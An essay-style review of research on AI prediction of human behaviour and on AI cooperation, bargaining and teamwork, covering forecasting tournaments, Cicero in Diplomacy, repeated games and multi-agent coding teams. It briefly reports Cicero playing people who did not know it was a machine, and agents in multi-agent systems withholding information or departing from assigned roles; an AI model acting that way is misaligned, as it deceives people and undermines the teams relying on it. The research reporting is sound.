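The evidence is thinner for wants and intentions than for beliefs. Most of the 58 papers in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) deal with false beliefs, and GPT-4o inferred desires least consistently. The evidence is thinner still for people who react to the one predicting them. People dealing with each other or with a machine try to guess what the other will do, and they may change their plans when they are predicted. Story characters like Mary and Sally can't change their plans in response to a prediction, and a player who always chooses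 rock isn't trying to guess the next move.

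## How well AI systems predict what people and societies will do

Real people are harder to predict than characters like Mary or Sally, because no author has decided in advance what they will do. Predicting people can mean predicting what a particular person will choose, the average result of an experiment on many people, or an event that many people produce by reacting to one another, such as a riot or an election.

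A system can predict individuals' answers well but fail to predict how overall opinion will change, or the reverse. If a hundred people read a leaflet about a bus lane and five change their minds in favour of the lane, a model that predicts everyone will repeat their earlier answer is right about 95 people but wrongly predicts that the leaflet will have no effect. Another model might predict the five-point rise in support exactly, but not which five people will change their minds.

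Events can also be hard to predict because a small difference between individuals can change the outcome, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with a hypothetical crowd. A hundred people are standing in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, one needs one other person, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first throws a stone, which brings in the second, and in the end all hundred riot. If somebody who needs two others replaces the person who needs one, the first person throws a stone and nobody follows. The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, but one produces a hundred rioters and the other produces one, so a model could be right about 99 of these people and still be completely wrong about the size of the riot.

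### Forecasts that change the event

People may also react to the forecast itself. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe. For every point by which the forecast puts her above 50%, she loses a quarter of a point. If p is the published forecast and v is her actual share, then:

v = 60 − 0.25(p − 50)

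Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if no forecast were published, but loses a quarter of a point for each point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would then get 57.5%, but a forecast of 58% would be correct, because 60 − 0.25 × 8 = 58. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast, which is harder to learn than how they would vote without it.

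If people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose everyone in a town avoids the beach if more than half the town is forecast to go, and everyone goes otherwise. Any number the forecaster announces will be wrong, though a forecaster who told nobody could be right every time.

In most research on AI prediction, the subjects never see the predictions made about them. The results therefore provide little evidence about forecasts that a whole society reads and acts on.

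### Ten million choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict what individuals choose in psychology experiments. They collected the records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote them as text. In some experiments, people chose repeatedly between slot machines whose payouts they had to discover. Binz and colleagues added new parameters to the open model Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and adjusted only these so that the model would give higher probabilities to the choices people had made. They trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and kept the rest for testing.

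Their measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual choice, averaged over all choices. Converting the averages back into probabilities makes them easier to read:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
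| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The typical gain was modest, from 57% to 64%, but one model achieved it across tasks that had each needed their own. The last row is less impressive than it looks. The reasoning problems came from the American law school admission test, whose questions have five possible answers. If the experiment kept all five, an even guess would have given each a 20% probability.

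In an earlier study, participants tried to guess the strategies of human players and of an artificial player in economic games, and did better with the humans. Centaur showed the same pattern when tested, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for the artificial one.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges its remarkable performance but questions whether reproducing people's behaviour is evidence that a model works as people do. A forecaster doesn't need to settle that question. For social prediction, it matters more that an experiment with slot machines or a memory test involves one person doing a task, with nobody else trying to anticipate what that person will do next.

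### A thousand people and their simulated doubles

Predicting what a particular person will do outside the laboratory requires knowing something about them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave a language model some of this information about each participant and told it to answer other questions as that person would. Two weeks later they asked the participants the same questions again, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

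In the original version of the study, the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own second answers, as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recounts. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from September 2026. The new results on a standard social survey show what such a percentage is worth:

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches with the person's first answer |
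|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given only the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given the same, and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, and the simulations that used interviews were 87% as accurate as that. But giving everybody the most common answer would be 75% as accurate. Using people's age, race, politics and similar facts added only about one point to the accuracy of that rule, while using the interview added ten.

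The interview did not help predict people's choices in the economic games, which included the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed by an average of 0.27 when the model had only demographics and 0.29 when it had all the data, including the interview. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. The simulated players were too rational, choosing the highest-paying option more often than the real players did.

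This result gives some support to Lawless, who holds that what people say about themselves is a poor guide to what they do. But people's choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90, so there was a stable pattern to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal a person's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding questions about how people would divide money between themselves and others, which would test that explanation.

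### Why missing variety matters

Researchers often call a simulation of a particular person a "digital twin". Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) tested such twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

Park and colleagues found the same distortions, which shrank when the model had better information about people. The spread of the model's answers was 70% of the real spread when it had only demographics and 87% when it had interviews and surveys. The simulated people's attitudes also matched their ideology more closely than real people's do, with fewer conservatives who like unions and fewer liberals who own guns. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the simulations with demographics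 and 0.38 in those with interviews and surveys.

A simulation with 87% of the real spread might be good enough for estimating a survey average, but it would change the outcome in Granovetter's square. If it kept the average threshold at 49.5 but shrank everyone's distance from that average to 87% of its original size, the lowest threshold would rise from 0 to about 6. Nobody would throw the first stone, and the simulated crowd would go home. The same problem could affect simulated societies, such as the one in a study of universal basic income with more than 10,000 simulated people, which *Conditional Endorsement* mentions. Adding more simulated people would not bring back the unusual people who act first.

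### Experiments: the right order and the wrong size

Errors about individuals matter less if the aim is to predict an average. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments involving 105,165 Americans. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, whose results GPT-4 could not have read.

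A model whose predictions correlate highly with real effects can tell strong treatments from weak ones but still be wrong about how strong they are. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulations that used interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects but typically overestimated their size by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for simulations that used only demographics.

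A researcher who planned an experiment around a predicted effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the participants needed, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Someone who only wanted to know which of five messages works best could still use the same predictions with some confidence. Five experiments are also a very small sample, and Park and colleagues chose them partly because about a thousand participants would be enough to detect their effects.

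### Six outcomes at age fifteen

Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes, which take longer to unfold than a survey and depend partly on other people. Their Fragile Families Challenge used a study that had followed American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Using 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

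The organisers gave the teams the true outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The score was:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the real outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the predicted outcome, and ȳ is the average outcome among families in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting that average for every family scores 0.

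The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, since √0.8 is about 0.89. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

The methods, the data or the unpredictability of the families' lives could have limited the predictions. The teams used a wide range of methods, including machine learning, but made similar mistakes. The size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method, so a more sophisticated method would probably not have done much better with the same data.

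The data covered only a few thousand families, a small sample for learning which of nearly 13,000 variables matter, and a questionnaire leaves out most of what happens in a home. But even a perfect record up to age nine would not include later events. If a factory closed when the child was thirteen, the earlier interviews would not have shown which parent would lose a job there.

Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families to learn why the predictions had failed. They distinguished errors that no model could avoid using the available variables from errors caused by having too few examples to learn from. Collecting more variables could reduce the first kind. For example, an interview at age fourteen might have recorded the factory closure.

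Richer data have since helped with some outcomes. Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on sequences of life events from Danish registers covering millions of people, and it predicted early deaths more accurately than the other methods they tried. Such registers record age and illness long before a person dies, so this doesn't show that a child's grades would be equally predictable. Detailed interviews also improved Park and colleagues' simulations, but these predicted answers given at about the same time, not six years later. Nobody knows how much a larger and more detailed study would improve on the predictions in the Challenge.

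### Two misses and the Brier score

Forecasters of public events have a similar problem, and they deal with it by giving probabilities. To score these, tournaments commonly use a measure that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event really has probability q, the score a forecaster can expect on average is:

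q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster with the same information can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by giving an honest and accurate probability.

Suppose there are twenty events that each have a 25% chance, and five of them happen:

| Forecast for every event | Score on each of the 5 that happened | Score on each of the 15 that did not | Average |
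|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |

The forecaster who says 25% has the best average score but looks wrong on five events. Someone who cited only two of those five could make the forecaster who said 75% look better.

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran forecasting tournaments and called the most accurate participants superforecasters. In one of their comparisons, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. In a footnote to his 2026 review, Lawless again picks out Brexit and Trump's 2016 victory as superforecasters' failures, but he doesn't give the probabilities they had assigned.

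If the superforecasters had put each event at 25%, each outcome would count against them, with a score of 0.5625. But a quarter of the events that forecasters put at 25% should happen. To show that they forecast badly, a critic would need to find that such events happened much more often than that over many questions. Two famous cases chosen afterwards can't show this, though they would be much stronger evidence against the forecasters if both events had been put at 1%.

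### Machines against professionals

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections (as quoted by a commenter on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil). They thought this especially likely if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

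Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has been testing something close to this since 2024. It sets the same questions to AI systems and to professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' answers so that no system can copy them. Claims that rest on questions already resolved are less reliable, because news of the outcome can leak into a system's research, as *AI Forecasting in 2026* warns. The results so far compare a team of top AI systems with a team of professionals. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

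| Season | AI team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus (2026) projected in February 2026 that AI would forecast more accurately than its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The gap had almost closed by the end of that spring. The spring comparison covered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. According to Metaculus, the AI team was ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though there were too few of each type to be sure. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but when the AI team was more accurate, its margin was often larger.

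Nine of ten professional forecasters beat every individual AI system in the spring, but only four of ten did by the summer, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Wilson also found that adding weak systems to a team of AI systems worsened its performance. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08 against the professionals.

Metaculus runs a public forecasting contest each season called the Metaculus Cup. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, said he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system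 beat those of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

In the spring Cup, humans came first and second and an AI came third. There were only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and with so few, luck can easily decide the order at the top. The human entrants were also not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI start-ups, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier, the forecaster had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

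### The dispute over the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet gives an estimate of their probability.

Superforecasters still led on both kinds of question when the company Good Judgment wrote *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, after the scoring changed in March 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market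 questions.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be quite common if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. A small real difference in either direction would also fit the data. The Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It says this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

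Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the superforecasters of 2024 had hardly updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone, although research by Tetlock and Mellers's project had found that teams beat individuals. It also complained that some market questions were easy to answer from records, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.

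These objections are reasonable, even though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making them. Its argument about a US interest-rate decision in September 2025 is weaker. Before the decision, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The rate was cut, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, only slightly worse than a perfect score of zero. Like the Brexit vote, this single case tells us little about how accurate superforecasters are.

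It is unclear how much AI systems add to what they read. ForecastBench gives them the market price, and a system can do well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August with the market price and found that 442 had done worse. None had clearly done better after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck alone. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to clearly beating the price, so the comparison doesn't favour the humans either.

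Some developers have made money by betting against market prices. Hindustan Times reported that one of those behind the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which is hard to do by copying the market. But many people bet, and newspapers write about the few who get rich, so a single fortune is weaker evidence than a record of all the bets would be.

By December 2026, no AI had clearly outperformed a team of professionals, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull ahead had narrowly held. A prediction that people would stay clearly ahead would have failed, at least for questions a few months out. The tournaments are an imperfect test of the claim because they mix politics with share prices and technology. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), published by Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, is a closer match. It compares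 forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies. Even this comparison does not fully separate people from machines, because human forecasters now use AI for much of their research.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Nearly all of these questions ask what will happen, but someone who wants to change what happens needs to know what will follow if they act. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts there expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

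A correct answer to a conditional question may still be no use for making a decision. For example, unemployment may be higher after a government falls because a recession caused both, and nobody can rerun history with the government still in power to check. The Institute is therefore experimenting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what difference it makes, as often as they like. A forecaster that does well there will have shown that it can distinguish causes from coincidences in a simulated world with fixed rules.

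Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Earlier in 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. Misses in the same direction year after year are better evidence of a fault than a single miss like this one or Brexit. However, the events are related, and some experts think they should count as one large mistake.

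AI predictions over many years are the least tested. The Metaculus Cup tests forecasts only up to four months ahead, and competent AI forecasters are too new to have a long-range record. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks human judgement is still better for long-range predictions, but he has no rigorous test to show it.

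## How well AI systems cooperate, bargain and work in teams

Games, negotiations and shared tasks test interdependence more directly than false-belief stories or election forecasts do, because the system and the other participants have to adjust to each other as they act. A negotiator has to tell the other side what she is offering, and they react to it, whereas a forecaster can keep her forecast to herself.

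### What partners need from one another

Herbert Clark, who studied how people use language, described joint activity as a sustained series of actions in which what each party does depends on what the other does. A duet is a joint activity, while two solos in neighbouring rooms are not. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, applied the idea to people who work with robots. They argue that partners need three abilities:

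- **Observe.** Each can see what matters about the other's situation, knowledge and progress.
- **Predict.** Each acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- **Direct.** Each can change what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply in both directions, so a robot that understands people well but confuses them is a poor partner. Helping someone can also make the helper dependent on them. A blind man relies on his guide dog to see the way, and the dog relies on him to choose the destination.

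Johnson and colleagues call a dependence "hard" if the job cannot be done without it, as when a railway engine needs a wagon to deliver freight. They call it "soft" if it only makes the job go better, as when a good colleague mentions that it has started to rain. They suspect that such optional help often separates great teams from good ones. They also expect team members to observe each other all the time, whereas Lawless thinks that observing a team disturbs it.

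### Cicero's planner and its language model

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe on the eve of the First World War. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. One player's army can support another's, but no promise is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that played the game with people who did not know they were facing a machine.

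Programs mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves, but Meta's team found that this doesn't work for Diplomacy. A program that was superhuman in two-player versions did badly in games with several humans, even when no talking was involved, because its moves did not fit what human allies expected. A program that learns only by playing copies of itself can settle on conventions that work among the copies but not with people.

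Cicero therefore combined a planner with a language model that had learned from the messages in 40,408 human games. It worked in five steps:

1. It estimated what people would usually do in each player's position, given the board and the conversation.
2. It adjusted these estimates on the assumption that the players also wanted good results.
3. It chose a good reply to the moves it now expected.
4. It passed the language model its own planned move and the move it hoped for from the other player, and the model wrote a message to match.
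5. It discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message. The second step assumes that each player i maximises:

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the probabilities with which player i chooses each move, π₋ᵢ is the same for the other players, and uᵢ is the result player i can expect. D measures how far πᵢ is from τᵢ, the usual human behaviour, and λ sets how much that distance counts. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best probability for a move is proportional to its usual probability multiplied by e^(value/λ).

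Suppose people in Germany's position keep a promise 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth one point more. With λ = 10, the formula predicts an attack 22% of the time, close to the usual 20%. With λ = 1 it predicts 40%, and with λ = 0.2 it predicts 97%. But the value of attacking depends on what the other players will do, which depends on what they expect Germany to do. Cicero therefore repeated the calculation, updating each player's probabilities based on the others'.

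Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. No player sent a message during the games suggesting that they had recognised it as a machine, though the five-minute turns gave them little time to consider the possibility.

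*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) examined how much of Cicero's success at Diplomacy came from talking. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, only three of the seven players could send messages. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the margin of error included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In two dozen games against people, Cicero won nearly every time, but its opponents could reliably tell which player it was. Its messages dealt with immediate concerns, while top human players build alliances.

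The games between copies of one program probably understate the value of talk, since copies have less to explain to each other than strangers do. But Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn's moves, not how it would affect a relationship over the whole game. Cicero was therefore much better at predicting what other players would do than at directing it. Still, five years after Lawless and Sofge's question, a machine had an explicit, successful model of how seven players' choices depend on one another, in a game with fixed rules and a known score.

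Cicero was designed specifically for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiations, without special training.

### Holding a grudge and taking turns

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 simpler games. Each game had two players, two options per player and ten rounds. The options were called F and J so that familiar labels would not influence the models.

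The models did well in the prisoner's dilemma and related games, but partly by acting selfishly. If a partner failed to cooperate once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. With the payoffs from the kitchen example, a flatmate who spends nine rounds leaving the mess to a partner who always cleans earns 45 points, compared with 27 for cleaning too. The partner's score falls from 27 to 0, so their combined score falls from 54 to 45.

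In game theory, selfish play is rational when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a player after the final round, so a selfish player does not cooperate in it. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A high score in such a game is therefore weak evidence of social skill. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it became more forgiving and started cooperating again in the third round.

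The models did worse when they had to coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a version in which the person who gets their favourite scores 10 and the other scores 7, but both score 0 if they go to different places. A couple who take turns average 8.5 points each. If one person always chooses their favourite while the other takes turns, they end up together only half the time, and the first person averages 5.

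People often solve this game by taking turns, but GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated. Akata and colleagues confirmed that it could predict the partner's choices, so, like the models that predicted rock but did not play paper, it failed to act on its predictions. It coordinated better when they made it state a prediction before choosing. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 added human players. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the same instruction also helped with human players and made them more likely to believe that their partner was human.

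GPT-4's unforgiving play is not typical of all language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as the typical human player. Models that reason at length before answering may cooperate less. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this with several games, including a public goods game, in which players can put money into a common pot that grows before everyone shares it equally. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and the pot doubles. If all of them give everything, each ends up with 20 coins. If one player keeps his coins while the others give theirs, he ends up with 25 and they each get 15.

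Li and Shirado found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models and did less to punish those who broke the group's norms. Groups with more reasoning models also earned less over repeated rounds. Better reasoning about one's own advantage can therefore make a group worse off, so progress on mathematics or programming does not guarantee progress on cooperation. Models from different companies and generations also still diverge on cooperation, according to the title of the 2026 comparison, so a result for one model is a poor guide to the rest.

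### Haggling

Suppose a seller would accept anything above $60 and a buyer would pay anything up to $100. A deal creates $40 of value, and the price determines how they split it. Neither side knows the other's limit, so each has to infer it from the other's offers while revealing as little as possible about its own. A bargainer can fail by missing the deal, by taking too long to reach it, or by agreeing to a price that is worse than no deal.

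Earlier language models made elementary mistakes in negotiation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites studies in which they accepted offers worse than others available to them and gave in to hostile tactics. One remedy is to separate binding offers from the conversation around them, which makes it easier for a model to calculate what an offer is worth.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain with each other over supply contracts. It compared them with theoretically rational bargainers, who reach agreement within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. More capable models created more of the available value and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal. General ability therefore seems to help in bargaining, perhaps because so much of bargaining is working out what an offer is worth.

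Manner also matters when AI systems negotiate with each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), contestants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another. Negotiators with warmer instructions were more successful, much as "nice" strategies had been in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Dominant negotiators claimed a larger share, but dominance had no significant effect on several other outcomes. The contest does not prove that warmth caused the success, because GPT-4.5 rated the instructions for warmth and dominance, and contestants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects.

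### When two heads are worse than one

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner would have done alone. Working together tended to help when the person was the better of the two and to hurt when the AI was. Pairs also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

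A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses, an AI is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. At least one of them is right 98% of the time, so a doctor who always knew which of them was right would reach 98%. A doctor who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed would reach only 85%, which is worse than using the AI alone. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* that pairs were more likely to benefit when people could rely on the AI appropriately. They add that this is hard because explanations can make people accept an AI's advice whether or not it is correct.

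The average is weaker evidence about joint activity than it seems. In many such experiments the AI gives advice and the person decides, so the AI never has to respond to its partner. The experiments also predate current systems. If AI has since overtaken people at more of the tasks, more pairs would now be in the position of the doctor with the coin.

When an office worker and an AI work badly together, other people may have to deal with the results. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of American desk workers in which 38% had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work from colleagues, and estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. A study that measured only the sender's output would have counted this work as a gain in productivity. In their own survey of 1,534 Microsoft employees, Choudhuri and colleagues found that respondents disagreed about whether an AI should take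 the initiative at all, so unrequested help from an AI may please some workers and annoy others.

### Counting handovers in a kitchen

Most studies judge a team by its results, which can hide how little its members worked together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) instead counted instances of cooperation in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it.

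They described every action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. Before a cook can pick up an onion from the counter, there has to be an onion on the counter. An action aᵢ by one cook depends on an earlier action aⱼ by the other if:

add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ)

Here add(aⱼ) is the set of facts that aⱼ makes true, and pre(aᵢ) is the set of facts that aᵢ requires. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If Ann puts an onion on the counter and Ben picks it up, their actions form such a pair. The pair counts as constructive only if the onion contributes to the goal and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth.

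Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people to play a cooking game with four AI agents, called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. The agents had learned the game by trial and error and were not language models. There were two kitchens, one where the cooks had to hand each other items to make soup and one where either cook could do everything alone. The table gives the average results with human partners. An offer counts as "ignored" if the person did something that could have started a handover, such as putting down an onion, and the agent did not take it up.

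| Agent | Kitchen | Score | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Optional handovers | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% |
| COLE | Necessary handovers | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | Optional handovers | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| MEP | Necessary handovers | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | Optional handovers | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% |
| HSP | Necessary handovers | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | Optional handovers | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% |
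| FCP | Necessary handovers | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

When handovers were necessary, the score correlated at 0.81 with the number of constructive handovers, as expected, since no soup could reach a customer without them. When handovers were optional, the correlation was only 0.19, and COLE earned its best score in the kitchen where it cooperated least.

In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the agents handled hard dependence fairly well and soft dependence badly. The figures for ignored offers probably overstate the problem, since a player may put down an onion just to free his hands. But the agents also failed with a scripted partner that only supplied onions. Two of the four ignored every onion it offered, and COLE ignored 89%.

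The cause seems to be the training, which rewarded the agents for soup but not for cooperation. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive handovers while training three of the agents, handovers rose steadily and the score stayed about the same. They call these experiments preliminary, and the new reward might also teach an agent to pass onions that nobody needs, but the result is evidence against this failure being permanent.

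### Agents in teams with other agents

Developers often split a job among several language-model agents, for instance by making one the programmer and another the tester. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures found in records of such teams into 14 kinds. Some came from the system's design, such as an agent departing from its assigned role, and others from poor checking, such as a team stopping before the result had been tested.

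About a third of the failures occurred between agents, such as when one withheld information another needed, ignored what it had been told, or guessed when it should have asked. These are failures to observe and direct other agents. A team that communicates perfectly can still be bad at programming, so the taxonomy does not show how much better a team would do without these failures.

*CooperBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much worse agents perform when they have to cooperate. It gives two coding agents different features to add to the same piece of software. Each feature can be written separately, but the two may clash if the agents don't coordinate. Success rates were on average about 30% lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent did both jobs. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke agreements, and had wrong expectations about each other's plans.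 Occasionally they divided up roles or negotiated without being told to.

Comparing teams with a single agent puts the teams at a disadvantage, because a single agent can see the whole job. Two people would also struggle to beat one person who could remember everything and never got tired. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, the agents could write the code, so most of the teams' loss in performance must have come from working together.

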